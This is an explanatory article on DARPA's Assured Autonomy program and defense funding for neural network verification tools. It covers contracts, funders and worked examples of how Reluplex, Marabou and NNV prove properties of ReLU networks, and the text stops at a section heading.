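# DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and US defense funding of neural network verification tools

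## What the program set out to do and the ideas it rested on

In August 2017, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Defense Department, announced a research program called Assured Autonomy. The program concerned vehicles that contain trained neural networks, such as drones, driverless trucks and undersea robots. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Networks had become good at interpreting camera images and steering, but engineers had no accepted way to show that one was safe. DARPA and the research offices of the Air Force and the Navy helped pay for software tools meant to prove mathematically how a network will behave, such as NNV, Verisig and Marabou.

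Sandeep Neema, the DARPA manager who started the program, explained its goal to prospective bidders in a slide briefing, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017). He asked for design and analysis methods that would "guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments". A footnote defined assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", which is much weaker than a guarantee. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), a budget document for research, development, test and evaluation, has "uncertain" where Neema had "adversarial". This is a weaker requirement, because an adversary looks for the worst input available, while uncertainty only means that nobody knows which input will come.

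DARPA planned to release the results as public tools for both commercial and defense engineers. Defense officials call it "transition" when a research result passes into a fielded system, an acquisition program, an official rule or a product. A program can succeed on its own test vehicles without any of its results making that transition.

### Why a trained network defeats ordinary safety engineering

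Suppose an aircraft is taxiing with no pilot aboard. A neural network processes images from a forward-facing camera and sets the angle of the nosewheel to keep the aircraft near the painted centerline. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a similar case, in which teams working with Boeing took on centerline tracking, an ability that unmanned aircraft would need at airfields and on carrier decks.

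If programmers had written the steering software by hand, a safety engineer could take a requirement ("when the aircraft is left of the line, steer right"), find the code that implements it, and check it. The network has no such code, because its behavior depends on all the weights together and no single weight represents the painted line. Even the requirement is hard to write down precisely, because nobody can list which combinations of pixel values count as a picture of a taxiway at dusk with rain on the lens.

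A network like this is a learning-enabled component, or LEC, a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data. DARPA's program web page, *Assured Autonomy*, uses a deliberately broad definition that includes image classifiers, controllers trained by trial and error, and components that keep learning while in use. Neema contrasted two kinds of car brake. Engineers can assure the safety of an electronic brake that a driver operates, but he held that they could not do so once a camera, a trained network and an adaptive controller control when the car brakes.

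More testing does not close the gap. Even a camera image shrunk to 8 by 16 gray pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256^128 possible versions, or about 10^308. Most are noise that no camera would record, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test. A correct answer on one image is also weak evidence about similar images, because networks sometimes respond very differently to two images that look the same to a person.

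Engineers could instead run the vehicle until they know its accident rate and compare that with the rate for human operators, but this takes a very large number of runs. To be 95 percent confident that failures occur in fewer than one trial in a million, a tester needs about three million trials in a row without a failure. The count starts again whenever the network is retrained, because a retrained network is a new system. Neema cited a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that testing self-driving cars this way would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. In announcing the program, DARPA (2017) said that simulation reduces the number of physical trials but gives little confidence about rare events with severe consequences. DARPA also pointed to a problem with existing safety standards, which assume that a system stops learning once it enters service.

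### Proof about the network, and about the aircraft

Formal verification is the alternative to sampling. It means proving by computation that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set, including all those that nobody tested. A toy version of the steering network shows how this can work. Let the input x be the position of the painted line in the image, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and let the output u be the size of the steering correction in degrees:

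u = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Most networks that the program's researchers verified consist of layers of weighted sums with a ReLU after each sum. Here the two terms add up to the distance of the line from the middle of the image, so u always lies between 0 and 1. That range is the reachable set, which contains all the outputs that can arise from the given set of inputs.

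Computing the exact reachable set for a network of useful size takes a lot of computation, so many tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it, called an over-approximation. A quick method bounds each term separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the sum lies between 0 and 2. In fact the two terms are never positive together, so their sum never exceeds 1. If the safety property is that the correction stays under 3 degrees, the method can still prove it, because the true set is safe whenever the larger set is. If the limit is 1.5 degrees, the property is still true, but the method cannot prove it.

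Such a method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. It is not complete, because it may fail to reach an answer, whereas a complete method always reaches one given enough time. A complete method can solve the toy problem by splitting it into cases. When x is positive the second term is zero, when x is negative the first term is zero, and in both cases u stays at or below 1. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs can produce up to 2^300, or about 10^90. A complete method could therefore take far too long to be practical.

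All of this concerns the network alone, which makes it open-loop verification. It leaves out the aircraft, and a small output error can do harm if it persists. An aircraft rolling at 5 meters per second with its nose a steady 5 degrees off the line drifts about 4 meters sideways in ten seconds. Closed-loop verification covers the network while it steers a modeled vehicle over time. The vehicle is called the plant, and equations of motion represent it. For a taxiing aircraft a simple version is

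dy/dt = v sin θ  and  dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ

where y is the distance from the centerline, θ the heading relative to it, v the speed, L the distance between the front and rear wheels, and φ the nosewheel angle that the network chooses. A tool begins with a set of starting states, say all positions within a meter of the line and all headings within 5 degrees. It works out which images the camera could record from those states, which angles the network could output for those images, and where the aircraft could be a tenth of a second later. Then it repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the successive sets touches the edge of the taxiway, the modeled aircraft stays on it for as long as the calculation runs.

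The program's researchers met two difficulties. First, over-approximations grow, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the last one produced. An excess of 5 percent per step, if it compounds, makes the set more than 130 times too wide after a hundred steps. Second, short equations describe the motion of a taxiing aircraft, but no comparable equation gives its camera's image of wet concrete under a low sun, so any proof must assume something about which images can occur.

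### Conditional evidence

A proof of this kind therefore shows that the aircraft stays on the taxiway only if it behaves as the equations predict and the images resemble those in the model. Neema called such results conditional evidence. He proposed pairing them with software that checks the conditions while the vehicle is running, and labeled this approach the program's "key insight."

The framework for this was the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with each claim tied to evidence. For the aircraft, the top claim might be that it will not leave the taxiway. Claims about the brakes, the steering motor and the network would support it, each with test reports or proofs attached. Safety engineers already used such arguments for systems that do not learn. According to Neema, the validity of those arguments depended only on how accurate the models were and how much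 the tests covered.

When the aircraft uses a neural network, some of the evidence for its safety depends on assumptions that may not always hold. A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether those assumptions still hold. It might compare each incoming image with the training images and raise an alarm when mud covers the lens. In runtime assurance, the monitor also switches control from the untrusted component to a simpler trusted one when safety is at risk. The trusted component could be a routine that brings the aircraft to a halt. It needs no neural network, and engineers can verify it by ordinary means.

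In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, a paper from the program, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) point out that a system that changes through learning or adaptation can invalidate an assurance case that reviewers have already accepted. A written argument that engineers sign before the first run cannot reflect such changes. A dynamic assurance case is meant to address this problem. A computer re-evaluates it during operation using data from monitors, which requires assurance in a form that a machine can calculate. The paper covers how to quantify assurance but leaves the use of that measure in dynamic updates to later work, so part of the idea was still a plan in 2020.

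Monitors can also be wrong, so the "guarantee" in the program's goal could be no stronger than the monitors. If a proof rests on three assumptions and a separate monitor gives 95 percent confidence in each, confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85 percent. The program's researchers knew this, and the 2021 paper *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* is about how to combine such figures.

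### Four technical areas

Neema divided the work into four technical areas, with separate teams if necessary, and specified what each would hand to the others.

Work in the fourth area, integration and experimentation, came first. Its teams supplied the testbeds, simulators and design models, and wrote the challenge problems. These were defined tasks on a testbed, such as following a taxiway centerline, on which the other teams tried their tools. Neema required the problems to be unclassified and open to all the teams. He also barred any bidder who won a testbed award from working in the other three areas, so the people who set the tasks were not the ones whose tools were tested on them.

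Teams in the first area, design for assurance, used the platform descriptions to build tools for proof and simulation. For the aircraft, one product might be a proof that it stays on the taxiway as long as the network's estimate of its position is never off by more than half a meter. This evidence is conditional, and the condition was left to the second area, assurance monitoring and control, whose teams wrote the monitors and also looked for training methods that respect safety limits from the start. Teams in the third area, dynamic assurance, combined the proof and the monitors' reports into one assurance case, then worked with the testbed team to install it on the vehicle. They were also meant to guide the first two areas on what evidence the argument still lacked.

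Neema's example was an autonomous ship that had to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In the first phase the ship would learn to recognize other vessels, in the second to pursue an evasive one, and in the third to predict how both vessels move. He expected to fund two testbeds to show that the tools did not depend on one kind of vehicle. DARPA ended up with three kinds of vehicle, none of them a surface ship: aircraft with Boeing, a ground vehicle with an Army research center, and an undersea vehicle with Northrop Grumman.

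### Targets

The briefing contained a table of numerical targets for the three phases.

| Measure | State of the art in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of design-time proof | 10 or more dimensions, none with LECs | 20 dimensions, 1–2 LECs (low) | 40 dimensions, 2–4 LECs (mid) | 100 dimensions, 4–6 LECs (high) |
| Monitoring overhead | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
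| Items of conditional evidence in a dynamic assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

A dimension is one of the numbers needed to describe the system at a given moment. The taxiing aircraft above has two, distance from the line and heading, or three if its speed varies. An aircraft in flight has about twelve: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. For a method that has to cover the whole space, the difficulty grows much faster than the number of dimensions. With ten grid points along each dimension, 10 dimensions give 10^10 combinations and 100 give 10^100. To reach the last column, a method would have to avoid such a grid or prove properties of the parts and then combine the proofs. Neema listed research on architectures that support the second approach among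 the things he wanted.

Overhead is the share of the vehicle's computing resources that the monitors use. A small vehicle carries a small computer, so half of its capacity is a lot to use for checking. The reduction in trials was the most ambitious target. A thousandth of 10,000 to 100,000 trials is 10 to 100, which a team could run in a few weeks. With so few trials, nearly all the evidence that used to come from statistics would come from proofs and monitors.

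Neema marked the figures as illustrations and told bidders to propose their own measures, so the figures show what DARPA hoped for and were not contractual requirements. Some are also imprecise. The table does not define the labels low, mid and high beside the LECs, although a network with a hundred ReLUs and one with a million pose very different problems. Counting items of conditional evidence measures the size of an assurance case, but a large case can still be weak.

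### Three phases, and why the dates are loose

The plan had three phases, the first lasting 18 months and the other two 15 months each. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft* (2017) described the first as initial research and tool development, the second as enhancement, and the third as maturation and demonstration on the testbeds. Each phase ended with a demonstration.

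The usual dates for the program are 2017 to 2021, but neither year fits the plan well. DARPA announced the program and asked for proposals in August 2017, with a deadline that October. Its budget documents show no money for Assured Autonomy in fiscal 2017 and a first $14.7 million for fiscal 2018. Neema's schedule chart starts in May 2018, so the eighteen-month first phase would have run to the end of October 2019. A DARPA article from January 2020 reports that this phase had recently concluded, so the work was roughly on time at that point.

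Two 15-month phases take the chart to April 2022, where it ends with the final "capstone" demonstration. Other records suggest that the program was still running in late 2021. *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (Scherlis, 2021), a set of slides from that October by the director of the DARPA office that ran the program, includes it among the office's efforts. *Assured Autonomy* (DOT&E, 2022), a page from the Pentagon's test office, still described the program in the present tense on May 9, 2022, but it repeats DARPA's own description almost word for word and is poor evidence that work was continuing that spring. Individual contracts had their own end dates. A better label for the program would be "2018 to about 2022".

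### The four funding bodies

DARPA is one of four military bodies whose names recur in the acknowledgments of papers on these tools. Its deputy director, Highnam (2021), says in *Defense Innovation and Research* that its role is to "anticipate, create, and demonstrate" breakthrough technologies. It works through programs with a set goal and end date. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes how managers with limited terms run these programs and have wide freedom to take risks. Assured Autonomy continued after its first manager left, and by May 2022 the test office listed William Martin as project lead.

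The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) develops technology in-house, including neural networks that have flown the XQ-58A, an experimental drone, against simulated opponents. AFRL is also named beside DARPA on Assured Autonomy contracts, so work that credits both may have had only one funder. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), part of AFRL, gives grants for basic research, mostly to universities. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funds science and technology for the Navy and the Marine Corps, from university research to prototypes.

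One team could draw on several of these funding sources. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) credits a contract from DARPA and AFRL, a grant from ONR and another from the Army Research Office.

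## Who paid for which tool

The Defense Department publishes a short announcement for each of its larger contracts, and three of these announcements concern Assured Autonomy. HigherGov, a company that republishes federal contract data, reproduces the ones for Vanderbilt University (*FA875018C0089*) and HRL Laboratories, a research company in California (*FA875018C0092*). Its pages also list later changes to the contracts. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, carried the announcement for Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker now part of Collins Aerospace. That announcement gives only the terms at the time of the award.

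| Contractor | Value at award | Later value | Original end date | Later end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt University | $7,196,463 | $9,917,853 | April 26, 2022 | August 30, 2024 |
| HRL Laboratories | $9,961,662 | $12,613,504 | May 1, 2022 | September 30, 2024 |
| Rockwell Collins | $7,783,517 | – | April 26, 2022 | – |

Each announcement lists 34 offers. All three contracts came from the same call for proposals, so 34 is probably the number of offers for the whole program. The government agreed to repay the contractors' expenses, and the two companies also earned a fixed fee.

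The announcements list AFRL as the contracting activity, the office that signs and manages a contract, but DARPA provided the money. HigherGov lists DARPA's office as the funding office, and the payments came from a defense-wide research account, not the Air Force's own. A paper that credits both agencies under one of these contract numbers therefore had one funder, DARPA.

The Vanderbilt contract grew by 38 percent and HRL's by 27 percent, but this is weak evidence that DARPA liked the results. HigherGov attributes $957,561 of the Vanderbilt money to COVID-19 emergency acts, equal to about a third of that contract's increase. HRL's contract closed with $1.5 million of its increased total uncommitted. Both contracts stayed open for more than two years after the program's planned end in April 2022, and HigherGov lists no reason for the extensions.

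The announcements also make the program's starting date less clear. DARPA's budget listed no money for the program in fiscal 2017, but the government committed about $1.35 million in fiscal 2017 research money when it signed these three contracts in spring 2018. The Pentagon has two years to commit research money, so DARPA probably used what remained in another part of its 2017 budget.

### The other teams

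The three contracts were worth $24.9 million at award, or about $6.2 million a year over four years. DARPA had budgeted $14.7 million for the program in fiscal 2018. If DARPA kept spending at that rate, more than half of the money went to other teams, whose contracts are harder to trace.

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) gives the University of Pennsylvania's contract number, FA8750-18-C-0090, but not the amount. The number directly follows Vanderbilt's, so AFRL probably signed the two contracts at about the same time. Both universities worked with Northrop Grumman, according to DARPA (2020), while HRL worked with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center.

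Collins Aerospace names Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, a nonprofit research center, as its partners. The team first demonstrated its work on Boeing's system for taxiing aircraft. Galois, a software company, worked with Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes plans to train networks to be provably correct, generate tests from a symbolic model of the network, and write monitors in Copilot, a language Galois created with NASA. SAIL (2018), a verification group at Imperial College London, announced a grant from the program in March 2018. Neither Galois nor SAIL says how much funding it received.

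Even where the sum is known, it paid for more than a verifier. Vanderbilt's contract was for "an integrated design tool suite and reusable operation support components", and a tool for proving properties of networks would be only one part of that. HRL's contract covered design-time evidence, monitors and dynamic assurance cases, which are three of the program's four technical areas. Collins lists seven kinds of technology that its team set out to create, one of which is new methods of proof for LECs.

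### What the tool papers acknowledge

The best evidence of who paid for a particular tool is usually the acknowledgement in which its researchers name their funders. Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, is the oldest of the tools here. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) name one grant, from Intel. They also thank a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) official and people at Intel and Google for "valuable comments and support", which leaves open whether the FAA contributed money.

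*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and lists nine funders, none of them military. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents Vanderbilt's verifier, but the preprint has no funding statement. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of that verifier.

| Tool and year of paper | Defense funders named | Other funders named |
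|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 | none | Intel |
| Verisig, 2018 | DARPA (through AFRL), ONR | National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| NNV, 2020 preprint | no funding statement | no funding statement |
| Marabou 2.0, 2024 | none | NSF; US–Israel Binational Science Foundation; Ford; two Stanford centers; research councils of Britain, Israel, China and the European Union |
| NNV3, 2026 | DARPA (ANSR, a successor program) | NSF; Department of Energy |

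DARPA very probably helped to pay for NNV, although the NNV preprint does not document it. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, one of NNV's authors, also helps to run a yearly competition for verification tools and co-wrote the report on its 2023 round. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) credits Assured Autonomy under Vanderbilt's contract, FA8750-18-C-0089. That contract was two years old when the NNV preprint appeared, and it paid for design tools of this sort.

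The award numbers also include the fiscal year. In FA8750-18-C-0089, the first block identifies the office, 18 is the year and C stands for contract. By the same reading, the ONR award behind Verisig, N00014-17-1-2012, is a grant from fiscal 2017, which ended in September 2017. The Navy was therefore supporting the Pennsylvania researchers at least half a year before DARPA's contracts began.

The Marabou row covers version 2.0 and does not show who paid for the original, released in 2019. At that time Stanford, one of Marabou's two main developers, was part of the Collins team, whose tasks included new verification methods, so DARPA may well have paid for part of the first version. By 2024, many more people had worked on the tool, and the authors' grants came from funders other than DARPA. Wu and colleagues list which authors each funder supported; the Chinese grant, for example, supported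 one researcher in Shanghai.

The competition report by Brix and colleagues credits three AFOSR grants, eight NSF grants, two DARPA contracts and an Air Force summer fellowship program. This list covers support for writing the report, not funding for the seven tools that competed. Both DARPA contracts are Vanderbilt's, so they don't show who paid for a rival tool from Paris or Virginia.

### Work that came before the program

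Research on neural network verification was under way before August 2017, which suggests that defense money did not create the field. Katz and colleagues published *Reluplex* in February of that year and discussed earlier work in it. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had verified small networks by replacing their smooth functions with straight-line pieces and passing the result to a general-purpose solver. Their method could handle at most 20 hidden nodes (the units between a network's input and its output), while Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300.

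Other lines of work were under way in 2017. Alessio Lomuscio, who leads the group at Imperial College, and Lalit Maganti posted a method for ReLU networks in June, nine months before the group announced its DARPA grant. At Berkeley, Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Sanjit Seshia published a way to search for failures in vehicles with learned components, two years before Berkeley's VerifAI toolkit. Stanley Bak and Parasara Sridhar Duggirala used star sets, a compact way to represent sets of states, to analyze large linear systems. Star sets later became the core of NNV and of nnenum, a verifier from Bak's group at Stony Brook University.

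Vanderbilt's researchers had also started work before the contract. Tran and colleagues cite two of the group's earlier preprints, one from December 2017 on neural networks alone and one from February 2018 on systems with neural network controllers. In November 2018, Ivanov and colleagues called Verisig the first work to verify closed-loop systems of this kind. Vanderbilt's February preprint covered a narrower class of systems, those with a piecewise linear plant, but it came nine months earlier.

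DARPA's announcement described the program as "building on recent breakthroughs in autonomous cyber systems and formal methods". The 34 offers also suggest that the field already existed. Bidders had only about two months to respond, and they could hardly have produced so many proposals in that time without existing work to draw on, even allowing for those that dealt only with vehicles or monitors.

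Early work could still have benefited from defense money. Reluplex, for example, was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 small networks had replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which the Defense Department sponsors, did part of the research behind that system. Later researchers used the same networks to test NNV and Marabou, and the competition's organizers adopted them as a benchmark. None of the acknowledgements in the table mention Lincoln Laboratory's contribution.

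### How much credit the money deserves

There is better support for the weaker claim that defense money pushed an existing field toward vehicles. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove that a network gives certain advice in certain situations. They left for later the question of whether an aircraft following that advice would avoid a collision. DARPA asked for answers to this kind of closed-loop question. Teams in the program produced Verisig, which appeared about half a year after the first contracts, and NNV, which followed in 2020 with methods for both networks and controlled vehicles.

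The timing does not prove that DARPA's money was necessary. Tran and colleagues cite at least three other methods for closed-loop verification, all from 2019, by groups elsewhere. Academic interest in neural networks was growing quickly, and some of this work would surely have happened without the program. Measuring DARPA's effect would require knowing what the funded researchers would have done with other grants, which acknowledgements don't show.

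Acknowledgements do not show how much each funder contributed, so a grant that paid for a student's summer looks the same as one that paid for three years of programming. Ivanov and colleagues write that NSF supported Verisig "in part", and they give no sum for any of their three awards. DARPA, ONR and NSF can therefore each count the whole tool among their successes.

Credit is even harder to divide because the tools build on one another. Verisig turns a network into a form that two existing programs, Flow* and dReach, can analyze. NNV uses CORA, an older program, for vehicles with nonlinear equations of motion, and it includes two methods from a group at ETH Zurich. Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex, but by version 2.0 it used a newer search procedure by default, along with a way of tightening bounds that Wu and colleagues credit to NNV. DARPA's money thus also helped Marabou, whose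 2024 funding list does not include DARPA, and NNV benefited from research that DARPA had not commissioned.

The most successful verifiers of single networks were mostly developed outside the program. In the 2023 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, Marabou second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth, while NNV came sixth of seven. Among the top four, only Marabou has a visible link to Assured Autonomy, through Stanford. α,β-CROWN came from researchers at eight universities, none of which belonged to the teams described above. PyRAT comes from CEA, a French public research organization, and NeuralSAT from George Mason University in Virginia. A group did not need an Assured Autonomy contract to build a leading verifier, though the universities outside these teams may have had other military grants.

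The program may have mattered more for bringing together people who build verifiers and people who build aircraft. Stanford's researchers shared a contract with Collins, whose team Darren Cofer represented. In 2023 Cofer and two coauthors published a study that applied Marabou to an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Reluplex had started on the same kind of problem six years earlier, with money from Intel.

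## Proving properties of a network on its own

Open-loop verification starts with a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have. The tool must either prove that the property holds for every input in the set or find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. Marabou searches for a counterexample and proves the property by showing that none exists. NNV computes the reachable set and checks whether any part of it breaks the property. The bend in every ReLU at zero makes both methods harder.

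### A worked example

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

a = ReLU(x),  b = ReLU(x − 0.5),  y = a − 2b

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6. A graph would show that this is true, because y stays at 0 until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with five inputs and hundreds of ReLUs, so a tool has to calculate the answer.

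The simplest calculation uses plain intervals. Here a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the property. No input gives both a = 1 and b = 0, because a = 1 requires x = 1, where b is 0.5. Plain intervals ignore this connection between a and b.

A linear relaxation keeps part of the connection. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The relaxation replaces the equation r = ReLU(z) with three linear constraints:

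r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three lines enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the true ReLU. In the example, they allow a to be as large as (x + 1)/2, while b must be at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. Finding the largest y under these constraints is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The largest y is 0.75, at x = 0.5, where the triangle allows a = 0.75 but the true ReLU gives a = 0.5. This bound is better but still above 0.6.

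We can now split the problem at x = 0. If x is negative, both ReLUs output 0, so y = 0. If x is positive, a equals x, and we only have to use the triangle for b. Since b is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5, y is at most x and at most 1 − x, so it can't exceed 0.5. In both cases y stays below 0.6, so the property is true for every input.

This proof required treating only one of the two ReLUs exactly. Much of the skill in building a verifier is in finding the few ReLUs that need to be split and leaving the others relaxed.

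### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Marabou inherited its basic method from Reluplex. To prove that y stays below 0.6, Reluplex looks for values that satisfy the opposite condition, y ≥ 0.6, along with everything that defines the network. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Let p and q be the inputs of the two ReLUs in the example. The problem then has a linear part,

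p = x,  q = x − 0.5,  y = a − 2b,  −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,  y ≥ 0.6

and two case choices. Either p ≥ 0 and a = p, which makes the ReLU active, or p ≤ 0 and a = 0, which makes it inactive. The same choice applies to q and b. If no values satisfy all of this, the property holds.

A general-purpose solver can try the combinations of cases in such a problem, but this works badly. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues gave five existing solvers eight simple queries, all of which had a solution, about collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

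Reluplex is faster because it postpones choosing a case for each ReLU. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex keeps values for the variables that satisfy all the equations, although some may lie outside their allowed ranges. It repeatedly picks a variable that is out of range, moves it back and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. Sometimes it must rearrange an equation before it can change the variable directly, a step called a pivot. Reluplex also allows a ReLU's output to be temporarily wrong for its input, and it repairs such pairs in the same way.

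The example starts at x = 0, with q = −0.5 and all the other values at 0. The equations hold, but y is too small. Raising y to 0.6 means raising a to 0.6, which no longer matches p = 0. Setting p to 0.6 fixes that mismatch, but it also moves x to 0.6 and q to 0.1, so b should now be 0.1. Correcting b lowers y to 0.4, and a must rise to 0.8 to bring y back to 0.6. Another round raises a to 1.2, which would require x = 1.2, outside the input range.

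These repairs often find a counterexample without any split if one exists, but they could continue forever if none does. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues therefore had Reluplex split on a ReLU once it had repaired that ReLU's pair five times.

Reluplex also tightens bounds as it runs, which is enough to settle the example. A counterexample must have y ≥ 0.6, and b is never negative, so a must be at least 0.6. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so x equals a. This means x is at least 0.6 and b is at least 0.1. That raises the lower bound on a to 0.8, which raises the bound on b to 0.3, which in turn raises the bound on a to 1.2. Since x equals a and cannot exceed 1, there is no counterexample. This proof needs no split because it works backward from the violation, whereas the interval and triangle calculations used only the range of the input.

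Tightening has a similar effect in larger networks. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, tightening often settled the rest. Contradictory bounds also show which splits were useless. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but depends only on the first five, Reluplex can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

Katz and colleagues proved that the procedure is sound and complete, but the proof does not fully cover their program. The program uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. The researchers say these checks make a wrong answer less likely but do not guarantee soundness.

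### What changed in Marabou 2.0

Marabou 2.0 still combines linear constraints with case splits, but Wu and colleagues describe a new procedure, DeepSoI, for searching between splits. It adds up how far each ReLU's assigned output is from the correct value for its input, then tries to reduce the total to zero. In the worked example, the lowest possible total is 0.1, reached at x = 0.5, where a would have to be 0.6 but the ReLU gives 0.5. When Marabou has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total.

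Each split in Marabou also takes less computation now. At the start, Marabou adds a variable for the gap between a ReLU's output and its input. To make the ReLU active, it limits that gap to zero instead of adding an equation and recomputing the whole system. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the running time of the simplex component by more than half.

The original Marabou had limited support for tightening bounds across the whole network, but version 2.0 offers seven methods for it. By default, each time the search reaches a new state, Marabou passes the current bounds through the network layer by layer, using a linear relaxation related to the triangle above, and uses the results immediately in the search. Like the original, version 2.0 can also divide the range of the inputs and give the pieces to different processors, though by default it does this only for networks with ten inputs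 or fewer.

Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 queries. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

Marabou 2.0 can also produce evidence for its answers, which partly addresses the rounding problem. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. Marabou can record one such sum for every case it rules out, producing a certificate whose arithmetic a separate program checks. On a standard set of 180 collision-avoidance queries, it produced certificates for 113. These contained more than 1.46 million cases, of which Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 percent and a trusted outside solver confirmed the rest. In 2024, the option did not yet work with parallel processing, and a formally verified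 checker was still under development.

Researchers also continue to extend the original algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to convolutional networks, the kind that people commonly use for images.

### How NNV uses star sets

NNV works forward from the inputs and stores each set of points as a star set, which consists of a center c, a list of directions v₁ to vₘ called generators, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ. The set contains every point

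c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ  for which  Cα ≤ d

where the matrix C and the vector d hold the constraints. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues adapted star sets to neural networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2019. They credit an AFOSR award and Vanderbilt's Assured Autonomy contract. This is direct evidence, missing from the NNV preprint, that DARPA helped to pay for the method at NNV's core.

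In the worked example, the input set is a star with center 0, generator 1 and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. A network layer first applies an affine step, which multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector of constants. For a star, this means multiplying the center and the generators by W and adding the constants to the center, while the constraints stay the same. The example's first layer turns x into the pair (x, x − 0.5), so the new center is (0, −0.5) and the new generator is (1, 1).

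Star sets save the most time in this step. Earlier work at Vanderbilt described the same sets as polyhedra, by their faces and corners, and each affine step required slow conversions between the two descriptions.

A ReLU needs more care. In exact mode, NNV first finds the range of the ReLU's input over the star. If the input is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing. If it is never positive, NNV sets that coordinate to zero. If the input can take either sign, NNV cuts the star in two by adding a constraint to each half, then sets the coordinate to zero in the negative half. The example ends with three stars:

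| Constraint on α | a | b | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.5 | α | 0 | α | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 ≤ α ≤ 1 | α | α − 0.5 | 1 − α | 0 to 0.5 |

Together they give the exact range of y, from 0 to 0.5, which proves the property. Two ReLUs could have produced four stars, but when α is negative, the input to b is negative too, so NNV does not cut that star again.

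Exact mode can also return every counterexample, because α still refers to the original input. Suppose the limit on y were 0.4. The second star breaks it when α is above 0.4, and the third when α is below 0.6, so the failing inputs are exactly those between 0.4 and 0.6. Tran and colleagues did this for a collision-avoidance network, using a property they had chosen so that it would fail. Of the 421 stars in the network's reachable set, 60 entered the forbidden region, and NNV computed all the failing inputs in about a second. A search such as Marabou's normally stops at one counterexample.

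In over-approximate mode, NNV adds a new coefficient and the three constraints of the triangle for each ReLU whose input can take either sign, instead of cutting the star. The example ends as a single star with three coefficients, in which the largest y is 0.75, so NNV cannot prove the property this way. It then searches simulated inputs for a counterexample, finds none, and reports the result as unknown.

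Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), who built their own implementation of both modes, note in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* that no convex set of linear constraints can fit the ReLU more tightly than the triangle. This is true of each ReLU taken alone, but the 0.75 in the example shows how much error can remain when two ReLUs depend on the same input. NNV also has faster, looser options, including a "relaxed star" mode, described in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), in which the user sets how much extra error to accept.

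### Why exact analysis can grow exponentially

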